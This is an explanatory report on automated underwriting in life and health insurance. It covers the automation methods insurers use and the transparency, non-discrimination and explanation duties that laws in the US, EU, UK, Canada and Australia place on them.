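# Transparency, non-discrimination and explanation duties for automated underwriting in life and health insurance

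## How a life or health insurer decides on an application

Underwriting is deciding whether to insure an applicant, on what terms and at what price. Life insurers underwrite most of the individual policies they sell, and health insurers underwrite some. Both now use software for part of this work, and sometimes for the whole decision. Over several decades, lawmakers in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere have required insurers to disclose how they decide, to keep certain characteristics out of the decision, and to give reasons to the people they turn down, and many of these rules were written before the software existed.

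### From form to offer

A 42-year-old American who wants $500,000 of life cover for twenty years starts by filling in a form. NerdWallet's consumer guide *Behind the Scenes* lists the usual questions, which cover her health, her family's medical history, and whether she smokes, drinks and exercises. If she reports a medical problem, she may also have to describe the treatment.

The insurer then checks the applicant's answers against outside records. *Understanding underwriting*, by the comparison site The Zebra, describes the main ones. An attending physician's statement is her doctor's report on her medical history and current health. The Medical Information Bureau (MIB) keeps a database of earlier insurance applications and the conditions reported in them. The insurer also looks at her driving record and past prescriptions. In the traditional process, she also has a physical examination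 and gives blood and urine samples.

Much of the underwriter's job is looking for places where these sources disagree. At Corebridge Financial, an American life insurer, underwriters compare the MIB report with the doctor's statement, the prescriptions, the laboratory results and the family history. If our applicant answered "no" to heart disease but her pharmacy record shows a drug prescribed mainly for angina, the underwriter will want to hear from her doctor before going further.

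Age, smoking and blood pressure are risk factors, facts about an applicant that an insurer uses to predict claims. The underwriter usually uses them to place the applicant in a risk class rather than work out an individual price. Members of a class pay the same rate if they are the same age and buy the same amount of cover. Thrivent, another American insurer, puts most people in "standard", healthier ones in "preferred" or "super-preferred", and people with complicated medical histories in "substandard" or "rated". Tobacco users have separate classes.

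The insurer calculates the premium for her class from a mortality table, which gives the share of people of a given age who die within a year. If the table implies 2 deaths a year per 1,000 people in her class (an invented figure), a year of cover costs the insurer 0.002 × $500,000, or $1,000, before expenses and profit. In a class with one and a half times the mortality, it costs $1,500. If the risk looks too high or too uncertain, the insurer refuses the application. A refusal is an adverse decision, and so is a higher price or worse terms than she would otherwise have had. According to Guardian Life, the whole process can take from 24 hours to six weeks.

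### Why insurers price by risk

An insurer could skip underwriting and charge everyone the same price. If claims will average 100 each for 100 people and 300 each for another 100, they total 40,000, so a single price of 200 breaks even.

Suppose an insurer charges everyone 200 and covers 100 people who cost it 100 each in claims and 100 who cost it 300 each. The first group pays twice what it costs, so half of its members decide the cover isn't worth it and leave. The insurer now pays 35,000 in claims for 150 customers, or about 233 each, and loses money at the old price. If it raises the price to 233, more low-cost people have a reason to leave, and if another 25 do, the average claim cost reaches 260. Economists call this adverse selection, where the people most likely to claim are also the most likely to buy. A competitor can draw low-cost customers away faster by asking a few health questions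 and offering them a price of 120.

The spiral isn't inevitable, because people dislike risk and many will pay somewhat more than their expected claims for insurance. But the pressure still affects policies sold without health checks. Guaranteed issue life insurance, for example, accepts every applicant without an examination or questionnaire, and NerdWallet notes that it is generally expensive and that coverage is capped at low amounts.

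Another argument for risk-based pricing is fairness. Filabi and Duffy (2021), in *AI, Ethics and Life Insurance*, point out that regulators let insurers differentiate between applicants, within limits, so that lower-risk people can pay less, and that such pricing can encourage people to take fewer risks. This incentive works for smoking but not for age or a parent's early heart attack, which applicants cannot change.

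### Why most health insurance works differently

Adverse selection depends on healthy people being able to go without insurance, and many health systems prevent that. Tax-funded systems such as Britain's National Health Service have no applications to underwrite. Other countries make everyone buy insurance. Dutch residents, for example, must take out a basic policy from a private insurer, which has to accept them and charge everyone on the same policy the same premium.

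The Dutch premium is an example of community rating, in which the insurer charges everyone in a pool the same price whatever their health, though some versions let the price vary with age or place. In the example above, community rating would keep the price at 200. That price can last only if low-cost people are kept in the pool, for instance by compulsion, a subsidy or a rule that people can join only at certain times of year. Since 2014 American insurers have had to sell comprehensive individual plans on roughly this basis, with subsidies and fixed enrolment periods. Large employers' plans reach a similar result because the insurer prices the workforce as a group.

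Some health insurers still underwrite individually. In Germany, self-employed people and higher earners can leave the public scheme for private cover, and private insurers ask about their health and may add a surcharge or refuse them. British private medical insurers commonly exclude pre-existing conditions. In the United States, Medigap policies pay costs that Medicare, the public scheme for older people, leaves to the patient. A Medigap insurer must accept anyone who applies in the six months after they are both 65 and enrolled in the part of Medicare that covers doctors' services. After that, in most states, it can usually ask about health and refuse applicants. Short-term plans, which cover gaps between other policies, fall outside the 2014 rules, so their insurers can generally refuse applicants with a past illness. The law of automated underwriting therefore mostly concerns life insurance,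 along with these parts of health insurance.

### Four kinds of automation

"Automated underwriting" can mean at least four things, which differ considerably in how easy it is to explain the decision on an application.

The oldest method is a set of fixed rules. For instance, an insurer might offer the standard class to an applicant who is under 50, wants less than $1 million of coverage, doesn't smoke and takes no drug on a certain list. A person wrote each rule, and anyone with the rulebook can find the one an applicant failed.

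A generalised linear model (GLM) is a standard actuarial formula that combines the separate effects of chosen risk factors into a predicted cost. In a common version the effects multiply:

expected cost = base × smoking factor × blood pressure factor × …

The actuary picks the risk factors and uses past claims to set a multiplier for each, so the formula shows the reason for the price. With a base cost of $1,000, a factor of 2 for smoking and 1.3 for raised blood pressure, a smoker with raised blood pressure has a predicted cost of $2,600.

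Insurers that use a machine-learned score give up that simplicity for accuracy. Typically the software builds hundreds of small decision trees from past cases, each correcting the errors of those before it, and adds up their outputs. The effect of blood pressure may then depend on age, prescriptions and credit history together, so it has no single multiplier. Because no one records a reason for a given score, analysts can only reconstruct one afterwards by estimating how much each input changed the score.

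The insurer then sets thresholds for which applications need human review. *AI in Life & Health Underwriting*, published by Gen Re, a large reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), describes a process in which low-risk cases go through without review and uncertain ones go to a person. It also describes how a model can repeat outdated decisions. In many Asian markets, underwriters have become less restrictive about diabetes over the past decade, as diagnosis and treatment improved. A model trained on the older decisions will apply the older standards to every applicant with diabetes, and so will keep recommending outdated refusals and surcharges.

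The newest kind is a language model, an AI system trained on text that can write questions, read answers and give reasons in words. Underwriters mostly use one to pull the relevant facts out of a long medical file, translate them if necessary and flag missing documents. Gen Re holds that such tools should assist the underwriter but not make the decision, chiefly because they sometimes produce false statements. In practice, the line between assisting and deciding is blurry, because a summary that omits a diagnosis can change the decision even though a human still makes it. A language model can also choose which question an applicant sees next, which involves it more directly in the decision.

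Controls that insurers designed for formulas do not fit language models well. A GLM is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same output. A language model may give differently worded answers to the same input, and sometimes the substance changes too. *Actuarial AI governance is lagging as adoption accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) reports on exploratory research by MIT and the Society of Actuaries, which found that governance frameworks built for deterministic models work less well with this kind of output.

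Real systems combine the four. A language model may extract a blood pressure reading, a machine-learned model may use it to calculate a score, and a fixed rule may turn that score into a refusal.

### Accelerated underwriting and how far it has spread

For applicants, the most visible change is that they may not need a medical examination, a practice insurers call accelerated underwriting. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators coordinate, explains in *Accelerated Underwriting* that the insurer replaces the examination with other data, such as prescription histories, driving records and credit reports, and runs predictive models on them. If there is too little data to judge an applicant, she goes back to the traditional process, which includes the examination. The first programmes reached the American market in 2012, according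 to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC group to fire up dormant work on accelerated underwriting guidance*, and they expanded sharply during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Some of this is external consumer data, meaning information about an applicant from outside the application and medical file. Some insurers order it before deciding whether an applicant qualifies for the faster route. Gen Re's *Individual Life Next Gen Underwriting Survey* (2025) covered thirty American life insurers. Of the 17 that answered a question about what they order at this stage, 47% named credit data and 35% prescription history.

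In the same survey, 59% of applications were eligible for an accelerated route, up from 42% in 2021. Of all applications, 12% were eligible for a decision with no underwriter and 47% for a faster route with some human review. The median time to a decision was 7 days, compared with 22 for the traditional process. Eligibility depends only on the product, the amount of cover and the applicant's age, so it doesn't guarantee an accelerated decision. PartnerRe's *Accelerated Underwriting* (2024), a survey by another reinsurer, found that an average of 25% of all applicants got through without the full process, with individual insurers ranging from 3% to 63%.

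When an insurer skips the blood test to decide faster, some people get a better class than they would have otherwise, and the insurer pays more claims than it priced that class for. About two-thirds of the companies that estimated this effect for Gen Re put the extra mortality at between 6% and 15%. To track it, 59% of companies use random holdouts, in which they examine a random sample of eligible applicants anyway.

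Regulators' figures are broader and, for life insurance, older. The NAIC's *Life Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* uses answers from mid-2023. Of the 179 companies selected, 76 were using AI or machine learning somewhere in the business. Twenty-nine had it in production for automated approval or denial, and 29 for assigning risk classes. The survey counted generalized linear models as machine learning but left out fixed scorecards, so a company that used only rules would have counted as a non-user. The numbers are surely too low three years later.

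Health insurers appear far more automated, but not in underwriting. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) reports that 86 of 93 companies were using AI, planning to use it or exploring it, and the NAIC put current users at 84%. Companies used AI for fraud, claims and marketing, but none had it in production to calculate the factors that set their prices, as one would expect under community rating. The survey covered only comprehensive and student plans, so it doesn't show how insurers use AI for Medigap or short-term plans, where individual underwriting survives.

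The best recent figures for Europe cover generative AI, which includes language models. EIOPA (2026), the EU's insurance supervisor, surveyed 347 insurers of all kinds in 25 countries. Nearly two-thirds were using generative AI, mostly at the proof-of-concept stage. Reported uses included extracting data from medical reports and assisting underwriters.

### Three duties

A transparency duty requires the insurer to disclose its general process for deciding on applications, such as the fact that it uses software or the kinds of records it consults. The insurer may owe this disclosure to applicants, a regulator or the public, and the duty applies whether or not it refuses anyone.

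A non-discrimination duty limits the decision an insurer can make. Underwriting consists of distinguishing between applicants, so the duty can't require insurers to treat everyone alike. The law therefore has to specify particular characteristics, of which race is the clearest case, or particular patterns of harm. Many laws allow a characteristic to affect the price only with actuarial justification, meaning evidence that it predicts claims.

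An explanation duty requires an insurer to explain an adverse decision to the person it affects. She wants to know why the insurer refused her in particular, and a general description of its methods won't tell her.

An insurer can meet one of these duties and fail another. If it announces on its website that it charges members of one religion 10% more, it has fully disclosed the price, but the price is plainly unlawful in most of the places discussed here. A life insurer may ordinarily refuse a man because he had a heart attack last month, but if its letter reads only "you do not meet our criteria", it has not explained the refusal to him.

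An insurer may truthfully tell an applicant that she pays more because of her credit history. She then has both disclosure and a reason, but she still doesn't know whether credit history is acting as a proxy, a permitted variable that affects the price partly because it is correlated with a characteristic such as race. Finding that out requires comparing the results for thousands of applicants, which she can't do from her own letter.

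Sometimes the insurer itself doesn't know the reason for a decision. Filabi and Duffy note that many insurers buy their models from outside companies that keep the details secret, but applicants are still entitled to an explanation of an adverse decision and a chance to dispute it. In the NAIC life survey, third parties developed 28 of the 52 models that insurers listed for automated approval and denial.

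## Race, sex, genes and health status: what insurers were barred from using

### Race and the equal-risk standard

In 1881 Prudential, an American life insurer, announced that the small policies it sold to working families would pay a third less when the person insured was a Black adult, though the weekly premium stayed the same. The company had compared deaths among its customers and found that Black policyholders died younger. Gale, Logue and colleagues (2022), in *Racial Discrimination in Life Insurance*, describe how competitors followed. Some charged Black customers more for the same policy, some sold them only inferior policies, and many refused to insure them.

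At the start of the twentieth century, white Americans could expect to live about 14.6 years longer than non-white Americans, so race would have passed a simple test of actuarial justification. But insurers used the evidence selectively. Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at Prudential, attributed the gap to inherited differences rather than poverty, and companies ignored the large differences in mortality among Black applicants with different jobs, incomes and health. Women died at lower rates than men at every age, yet many of the insurers that priced by race charged men and women the same.

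Massachusetts banned race-based life insurance premiums in 1884, and seven more states had passed similar laws by 1902. Heen (2009) found in *Ending Jim Crow Life Insurance Rates* that the major companies mostly responded by withdrawing from those states or telling their agents not to seek Black customers.

Most companies changed their practice only after the Second World War. Metropolitan Life equalised rates on some new policies in 1948, and by the early 1960s the industry had a standard mortality table that combined the races. Heen attributes the change to pressure from civil rights groups, the collapse of biological theories of race, and longer lives among both Black and white people, which let companies equalise prices while cutting them for everyone. Old policies stayed in force for decades, and in a 1988 NAIC survey 22 companies were still collecting race-based premiums. In 2000 American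 General agreed to pay $206 million, mainly to Black policyholders in five Southern states, some of whom had until that year paid up to a third more than white customers.

States led because they regulated insurance. The Supreme Court had held in 1868 that an insurance policy was not a transaction in commerce, which put insurance beyond Congress's power over interstate trade. The Court reversed its position in 1944, and Congress responded with the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, which returned regulation to the states. Under the Act, Congress can still override a state insurance law, but only with a statute that specifically relates to insurance.

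The states then passed unfair-trade laws based on a model the NAIC adopted in 1947. The model forbids unfair discrimination in life insurance rates between people "of the same class and equal expectation of life". In health insurance, it forbids unfair discrimination between people of the same class and essentially the same hazard. So if two 42-year-old non-smokers have the same medical history and risk class, the insurer can't give one a discount for being friends with the agent.

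But the insurer defines the classes. If race predicts mortality, two applicants of different races do not have an equal expectation of life, so the rule by itself doesn't stop the insurer from charging them differently. Later versions of the model law also forbid refusing or limiting cover because of race, sex, marital status, religion or national origin, but each state decides what to adopt. Gale and colleagues report that, as of 2012, only 17 states explicitly barred life insurers from using race to set premiums and benefits.

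They know of no American life insurer that openly uses race today, but they conclude that doing so would be legal in many states. That conclusion probably overstates insurers' freedom, because the Civil Rights Act of 1866 forbids race discrimination in making contracts nationwide. Plaintiffs relied on the Act in the lawsuits over old policies. A federal court refused to end the case against Metropolitan Life before trial, and the company settled.

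### Sex and the Test-Achats ruling

American law has gone less far on sex. Supreme Court decisions in 1978 and 1983 stopped employers' pension plans from using separate mortality tables for men and women. Life insurers still generally charge women less than men for policies sold outside the workplace.

The European Union set out to end the practice with Directive 2004/113, on equal treatment in goods and services. Article 5(1) provided that, in contracts made after 21 December 2007, the use of sex as an actuarial factor must not lead to different premiums or benefits for individuals. Article 5(2) let member states opt out by allowing proportionate differences where sex was a determining factor in the risk and accurate statistics supported this, provided they published the data and reviewed the decision after five years. The directive set no end date for the exception, and every member state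 used it for life insurance.

A Belgian consumer organisation, Test-Achats, and two individuals challenged Belgium's opt-out. Every government and EU institution that took part in the case defended the exception. In *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott* (2010), Juliane Kokott, who advised the court as Advocate General, called the European Commission's change of mind "astonishing", noting that the Commission had left the exception out of its original proposal and had called the price differences it allowed incompatible with equal treatment.

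The Court of Justice of the European Union struck the exception down in *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011). The court started from the principle that the law must treat comparable situations alike and may treat different situations differently. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, argued that men and women are not comparable because they present different risks. The court answered that comparability depends on the purpose of the legislation. The directive aimed at unisex premiums, and its preamble described the opt-outs as exemptions from that aim, so the legislature had already decided to treat men and women as comparable. It could phase the rule in, but an exemption with no time limit worked against the directive's objective and breached the equality articles of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.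 Article 5(2) became invalid on 21 December 2012.

This reasoning doesn't depend on whether sex predicts death, so the judges didn't need either side's statistics and accepted neither. Kokott's argument was more direct. According to *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and others*, a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons, she objected that insurers were using sex as a substitute for other distinguishing features. Her argument would apply to much more than sex, which may be why the court preferred the narrower one.

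The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) also confine the ban to new contracts, so a policy that renews automatically keeps its old price. Insurers may still use sex to calculate reserves, buy reinsurance and target advertising. They may also consider it when interpreting medical evidence, since some signs of disease mean different things in men and women. A factor that correlates with sex remains lawful if it is a risk factor in its own right. Occupational pensions fall under a different directive that still permits sex-based calculations.

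The broker LifeSearch compared British life insurance quotes a year after the change, and lovemoney published the results in *Women paying 20% more for life insurance* (2014). The largest rise was 20.4%, from £6.08 to £7.32 a month, for a 20-year-old woman who smoked. The quote for a 45-year-old woman who did not smoke rose by about 1%. The largest fall was 21.5%, for a 50-year-old non-smoking man, while a 30-year-old man's quote barely changed. Irish figures look similar. Reddan, in *Cost of life insurance jumps by as much as 25% for women*, reports rises of 1% to 25% for women and lower prices for men, but her examples compare 2009 with 2014, so they also reflect five years of other changes.

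These are selected quotes, and nobody seems to have measured the market-wide effect well. The European Commission's *Report on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC* (2015) judged the overall effect on prices "insignificant or moderate" but admitted it had little data. It put the initial cost to insurers at about €14 million in Spain and €7.7 million in the Netherlands. In Britain, HM Treasury's *The Use of Gender in Pricing Insurance Policies* (2019), which relied mostly on industry interviews, reported that premiums had stabilised and the costs of the change had faded. Britain kept the rule after leaving the EU.

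### Genetic tests and family history

A genetic test can reveal a risk decades before any symptom appears. People may avoid testing because insurers would want the results. Legislators have mostly acted to remove this deterrent.

The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA) bars health insurers, including Medigap insurers, from using genetic information to decide whom to cover or what to charge, and from requesting it for underwriting. Genetic information includes the genetic test results of the applicant and her relatives, and any disease that has appeared in her relatives, so a health insurer can't ask whether her mother had breast cancer. It does not include a disease the applicant already has, even if a gene caused it.

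GINA's insurance rules cover only health insurance. A life insurer can ask whether an applicant's mother had cancer and, in most states, can also ask for genetic test results. In 2020, Florida extended its own genetic law to life, disability and long-term care insurance. These insurers can't refuse an applicant or charge more because of a genetic test result unless a doctor has diagnosed a related condition. But the law's definition of genetic information expressly excludes questions about family history.

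Canada's Genetic Non-Discrimination Act of 2017 made it a crime to require a genetic test, or disclosure of its results, as a condition of a contract. The maximum penalty is a fine of C$1 million and five years in prison. Insurers also need written consent before they can use a result. In 2020 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the Act by five votes to four, ruling that Parliament could use its criminal-law power in a field that normally belongs to the provinces. The Act covers tests of DNA, RNA and chromosomes, so insurers can still use family history.

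Britain still relies largely on a voluntary agreement with the industry, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Australia bans life insurance providers from using genetic data to restrict coverage*. Under the Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance, which the government and the Association of British Insurers published in 2018, insurers don't require or pressure anyone to take a genetic test. They ask for the result of a predictive test only for Huntington's disease, and only for life cover above £500,000.

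From 2019, Australian life insurers also followed a voluntary moratorium on asking for genetic test results, except for large policies, such as death cover above A$500,000. A 2023 report from Monash University found that the moratorium did not adequately prevent discrimination. Parliament then passed a ban, which took effect on 8 October 2026 and applies regardless of the amount of cover.

Under Australian law, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Protecting genetic information is no joke* (2026), an insurer commits an offence if it takes account of underwriting in which anyone solicited or used protected genetic information. Soliciting includes asking for a complete medical record that may contain a test result. Prosecutors need not prove intent or show that the information changed the result, and the insurer is liable even if it outsourced the underwriting. The fine can reach 60 penalty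 units (the standard unit for fines in Australian statutes), and a separate civil penalty can reach 5,000 units.

An applicant may still volunteer a favourable test result. The insurer can use it if she or her doctor knowingly supplied it without being asked, she agreed in writing, and its use does not leave her worse off. Such a result can help her because Australian insurers can still ask about relatives' diagnosed diseases. For example, if a woman's mother had a cancer linked to a known mutation, the insurer may charge the daughter more based on family history unless it sees a test showing that she did not inherit the mutation. The British code lets applicants use favourable results in the same way.

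The newer life insurance laws restrict insurers' use of genetic test results more than their use of family history, although both may point to the same gene. GINA treats the two alike. The Australian approach removes the reason to avoid testing, which was the government's stated purpose in the Australian Treasury's *Legislation passed to ban the use of adverse genetic testing results* (2026). It is harder to defend as a rule about fairness, since people don't choose their parents' illnesses any more than their own genes. Rosemary Kayess, Australia's Disability Discrimination Commissioner, welcomed the ban in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *New protections end genetic discrimination in life insurance* but said that a broader review of insurance practices was still needed.

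### Health status and past cancer

The Affordable Care Act took the largest step. Before 2014, health insurers in most American states could refuse an individual applicant because of a past illness, exclude the illness from cover or charge more for it. The Act ended all three practices for comprehensive individual and small-employer plans. Rather than list forbidden factors, it lists the only four that may change the price:

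- whether the plan covers one person or a family
- the area where the customer lives
- age, with the oldest adults paying at most three times as much as the youngest
- tobacco use, with a surcharge of at most 50%

If a plan costs a 21-year-old non-smoker $300 a month, a 64-year-old non-smoker in the same area pays at most $900 and a 64-year-old smoker at most $1,350. Insurers cannot vary the price by sex, occupation or medical history. Federal rules define tobacco use as use four or more times a week on average in the past six months. States can be stricter, and New York and Vermont allow no variation by age.

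A closed list like this is much easier to enforce than a ban on particular characteristics. An insurer that added shopping habits to its formula would break the rule whether or not those habits predict claims or stand in for race. Life insurers face no such list anywhere in the United States.

Lenders often want a borrower to have insurance that repays the loan if she dies or falls ill, and a past cancer can make that insurance expensive or unobtainable long after recovery. Article 14 of the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive requires member states to set a period, no longer than 15 years from the end of treatment, after which insurers may not use data about a cancer diagnosis for a policy linked to a consumer loan. Member states had to adopt national rules by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026.

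This "right to be forgotten" is a narrow minimum. The directive generally covers loans of up to €100,000 and excludes mortgages, where the insurance matters most. It also does not cover life policies that survivors want for reasons unconnected with a loan. Several countries go further. France allows insurers to consider a past cancer for only five years after treatment ends, and since 2022 it has barred health questions for mortgages of up to €200,000 per person that the borrower will repay before turning 60. Dutch rules extend beyond loans to life and funeral insurance.

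A time limit suits cancer because the extra risk of death usually falls as years pass without a relapse. For many survivors, good evidence no longer supports a surcharge well before 15 years, the European maximum, so that limit may often forbid little that a careful actuary would want to do. Under a five-year limit, insurers will have to ignore some real differences in risk.

### Where actuarial evidence is still enough

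For disability and age, the law usually lets an insurer differentiate if it has evidence. The UK Equality Act 2010 permits an insurer to treat a disabled applicant differently if it relies on information that is relevant to the risk and comes from a source on which it is reasonable to rely, and if the treatment itself is reasonable. If good studies showed that people with well-controlled epilepsy had 20% higher mortality, they would support a modest surcharge but not a doubled premium. For age, the Act requires only relevant information from such a source, and it has no similar exception for race.

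Germany's General Equal Treatment Act has a similar structure. It forbids private insurers to disadvantage people because of race or ethnic origin, sex, religion, disability, age or sexual identity. It permits differences based on the last four grounds if they rest on recognised principles of risk-adequate calculation, in particular an actuarial assessment that draws on statistical surveys. It allows no exception for race or ethnic origin, and Germany removed the one for sex after Test-Achats. The emphasis on statistics could in principle help applicants with rare conditions, for which insurers have little data.

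In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 lets insurers classify risks in ways consistent with state law, as long as they don't do so as a subterfuge to evade the Act. State rules based on an NAIC model let an insurer treat a disabled applicant differently if it relies on sound actuarial principles or on actual or "reasonably anticipated" experience, a phrase that leaves much room for judgment.

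The EU Charter prohibits discrimination by both age and sex, yet evidence is enough to justify insurance pricing by age but was not enough for sex. In its 2011 guidelines, the European Commission explained that a legislature may provide from the start that pricing by age is not discriminatory, because people of different ages are not in comparable situations. Such a rule is not an exemption from equal treatment and needs no end date. This follows from the Test-Achats judgment, but it makes the result depend heavily on how the law is drafted. If the 2004 directive had declared at the outset that men and women differ for insurance purposes, the court's argument would not have worked as written.

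A better reason for treating age differently is that everyone who lives long enough passes through every age. A person charged more at 60 was usually charged less at 30. Higher charges based on sex, race or most disabilities don't balance out over a lifetime in this way.

### The case for pricing by risk and the case for sharing costs

Defenders of risk pricing usually begin with adverse selection. The argument is strongest in life insurance, because buying is voluntary and the customer chooses the amount. If insurers can't use genetic test results, someone who has just learned that she carries the Huntington's mutation could apply for $5 million of cover at the ordinary price. Defenders also appeal to fairness, because lower-risk customers pay more when insurers ignore a difference in risk, and they may be poorer than the people they subsidise. A government that wants to help people with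 genetic risks or past illnesses could do so through taxes and spread the burden according to income.

The history of race-based pricing shows why accurate prediction is not enough to justify a price. Black people's shorter average lifespans reflected poverty and exclusion, so charging them more on that basis added to an existing injustice. It also shows that insurers decide which differences to measure. A price can be accurate for a group as a whole but wrong for most of its members, since many people in a high-mortality group will live to 90.

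Solidarity means that people share costs regardless of their individual risk. The argument for it is that insurance exists to protect people from bad luck, and being born with a dangerous gene is bad luck, even though it happened before the policy began. When insurers price by individual risk, they cover only the uncertainty that remains after they assess the applicant. As prediction improves, less uncertainty remains to share, and the people who most need protection pay the most for it. The argument is strongest for health care, which people can't do without. It is weaker for a large life insurance policy, though buying a home often requires a modest one.

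A ban can also help a group in one product and hurt it in another. Gale and colleagues point out that race-neutral life insurance is on average a better deal for Black Americans, who have shorter lives, while race-neutral annuities, which pay an income until death, are a worse one. Under unisex pricing, women pay more for life insurance but receive more from an annuity than they would under sex-based pricing.

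Whether a ban shrinks the market depends on which information it removes. In an invented example, one buyer in 1,000 has a gene that makes claims ten times as likely. Ignoring the gene raises the average cost of claims by 0.9%, or by about 4.5% if people with the gene buy five times as often. Emily Oster and colleagues found in 2010 that Americans with the Huntington's mutation were up to five times as likely as others to own long-term care insurance, but few people have the mutation. A ban on all health questions would affect a far larger share of buyers, many of whom know they are ill.

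Gale and colleagues used a 2014 survey to compare life insurance ownership across American states. Ownership was about 3 percentage points lower in states with strong laws against race discrimination, but further tests suggested that these states regulate insurance more strictly in general. Relative to white residents, Black residents were no more likely to have cover in these states than elsewhere. The study therefore gives little reason to think that bans on racial pricing reduced coverage.

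Germany offers a cleaner test of a ban on pricing by sex, because its private health insurers charged women more before December 2012, while the public scheme never did. *The Effect of a Ban on Gender-Based Pricing on Risk Selection* (Huang and Salm, 2018) used a household survey to follow people who could choose between the two. In the years before the ruling, men were about 0.6 percentage points more likely than women to switch to private insurance each year. After the ban the gap narrowed, and among the self-employed it disappeared. Because women use more health care on average, private insurers took on a somewhat costlier mix of customers and left fewer costly customers to the public scheme. The study found no significant effect on premiums, but it measured them imprecisely. Private insurers could still ask about health, so the ban left most of their underwriting unchanged.

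The clearest warning comes from New York, which in 1993 required health insurers to accept everyone and use community rating, without making anyone buy insurance and without large subsidies. Over the next 15 years or so, its individual market shrank by more than 90%. Other causes contributed, including public programmes that took in some of the same people. Employers' coverage held up better. In a 2002 study, Thomas Buchmueller and John DiNardo compared New York with Pennsylvania and Connecticut and found no relative fall in small-group coverage, though people moved into cheaper plans with a restricted choice of doctors.

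Premiums in New York's individual market fell by about half when the Affordable Care Act added subsidies and a penalty for going uninsured in 2014. Congress cut the federal penalty to zero from 2019, but the national market survived, and sign-ups rose from about 11 million that year to 24 million in 2025 as subsidies grew. Subsidies for low-cost customers seem to have mattered more than the penalty. Life insurance has neither subsidies nor a penalty, so a ban on all health questions there would start from roughly New York's position in 1993.

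## The right to reasons and to a human decision, 1970 to 2025

An insurer can obey every ban on using race, sex or genetic information and still refuse someone because her file contains a mistake. In the 1960s, an American applicant usually had no way to discover the mistake. Companies such as Retail Credit (later renamed Equifax) sold insurers reports on applicants' health, drinking and home life, based partly on interviews with neighbours. Applicants seldom saw these reports. Congress responded with the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970.

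### A notice that names the source

The Act regulates consumer reporting agencies, companies that collect information about people and sell it to lenders, insurers and employers. According to guidance for insurers from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which helps enforce the Act, a report may include medical conditions, driving records and participation in dangerous sports. The Medical Information Bureau (MIB) is a consumer reporting agency under the Act. So are companies that sell prescription histories, according to settlements the FTC reached with two of them in 2007.

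At first the insurer's duty was slight. If it refused an applicant or charged her more, wholly or partly because of a consumer report, it had to tell her so and give her the agency's name and address. Congress expanded the notice in 1996 and again in 2010. Under the current text, in the U.S. Code's *Requirements on users of consumer reports*, the insurer must tell her:

- which agency supplied the report and how to contact it
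- that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the reasons for it
- that she can get a free copy of the report within 60 days and dispute any errors
- any credit score the insurer used, with the main factors that lowered it

The Act defines a credit score as one that lenders use to predict how people will handle credit. The last item therefore probably does not cover a score designed to predict death, even if a vendor calculates it from the same credit file.

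Suppose an insurer refuses our 42-year-old applicant because a prescription report lists a heart failure drug she has never taken. The notice names the company that sold the report. She can order a copy, see that a pharmacy confused her with another customer, and have the entry corrected. But the insurer doesn't have to tell her that the heart drug was the reason. If the report lists forty prescriptions, she has to guess which one led to the refusal. Congress designed the notice to make files accurate, and the FTC's guidance likewise says the notice is important because reports may contain errors.

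Insurers took a long time to apply the duty to MIB reports. An MIB report often only prompts an insurer to investigate, so the insurer could argue that it had relied on its own findings. In the mid-1990s, a quarter-century after the Act, the FTC announced an agreement under which MIB's members would send notices whenever a report played any part in a refusal or a higher price. The agreement covered 99% of individual life policies and 80% of health and disability policies issued in the United States and Canada. The FTC's guidance now includes the example of an insurer that investigates an applicant because of an MIB report and refuses her because of what it finds. The insurer owes her a notice.

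The guidance also tells insurers to send a notice if the report played even a small part in the decision. The Supreme Court took a narrower view in *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), a case about car insurance under the same provision. The Court held that a first quote can count as an increase, but only if the applicant would have paid less had the insurer ignored the report. An insurer that charges her $60 a month must send a notice if she would have paid $50 without a credit check, but not if she would have paid $60 either way, even if a better credit record would have lowered the price to $45. Insurers can therefore charge people with middling records more than those with the best ones without having to notify them.

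The Act has other gaps. An insurer that refuses someone because of her doctor's statement does not have to notify her, because her doctor is not a consumer reporting agency. A separate rule covers information from other third parties, but only in credit decisions. If the information came from a company in the same corporate group, the insurer must tell her so and, if she asks in writing, disclose its nature within 30 days. This duty does not cover information about that company's direct dealings with her.

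An applicant usually can't sue an insurer over a missing notice. In 2003 Congress added a clause barring private lawsuits for breaches of "this section". The clause appears in a subsection about credit terms, but most courts have also applied it to the insurer's notice duty. Under that reading, only public agencies can enforce the duty, and the FTC can seek at most $4,983 per violation.

### State laws that require the reason

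Some states filled the largest gap by requiring insurers to explain adverse underwriting decisions. They based their laws on the NAIC's *Insurance Information and Privacy Protection Model Act* (1981), which covers life, health, disability and property insurance. One of its stated purposes, in the text the NAIC printed in 1992, is to let applicants obtain the reasons for any adverse underwriting decision. About a third of the states adopted some version of the act.

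Under the model act, an insurer that refuses an applicant must either give her the specific reasons in writing or tell her that she can ask for them. If she asks within 90 business days, the insurer has 21 business days to send her the reasons, the information that supports them and the names of the institutions that supplied it. The insurer may send medical details to a doctor she chooses instead of to her.

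States have varied the procedure. The Minnesota Statutes' *Reasons for adverse underwriting decisions* requires written reasons from the start, so applicants need to request only the supporting information. The Nevada Administrative Code (1988) lets an insurer give its reasons orally when a decision leads to an oral request or inquiry.

These laws apply whether a person or a program made the decision, which makes them broader than most later rules on automation. Their weakness is that they count a refusal or an offer at "higher than standard rates" as an adverse decision, but not the loss of a discount. If our applicant hoped for the preferred class at $40 a month and the insurer puts her in standard at $52, she pays 30% more and has no right to a reason under the model act. If a credit report made the difference, federal law entitles her to know who supplied it, but she still won't know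 what in it counted against her.

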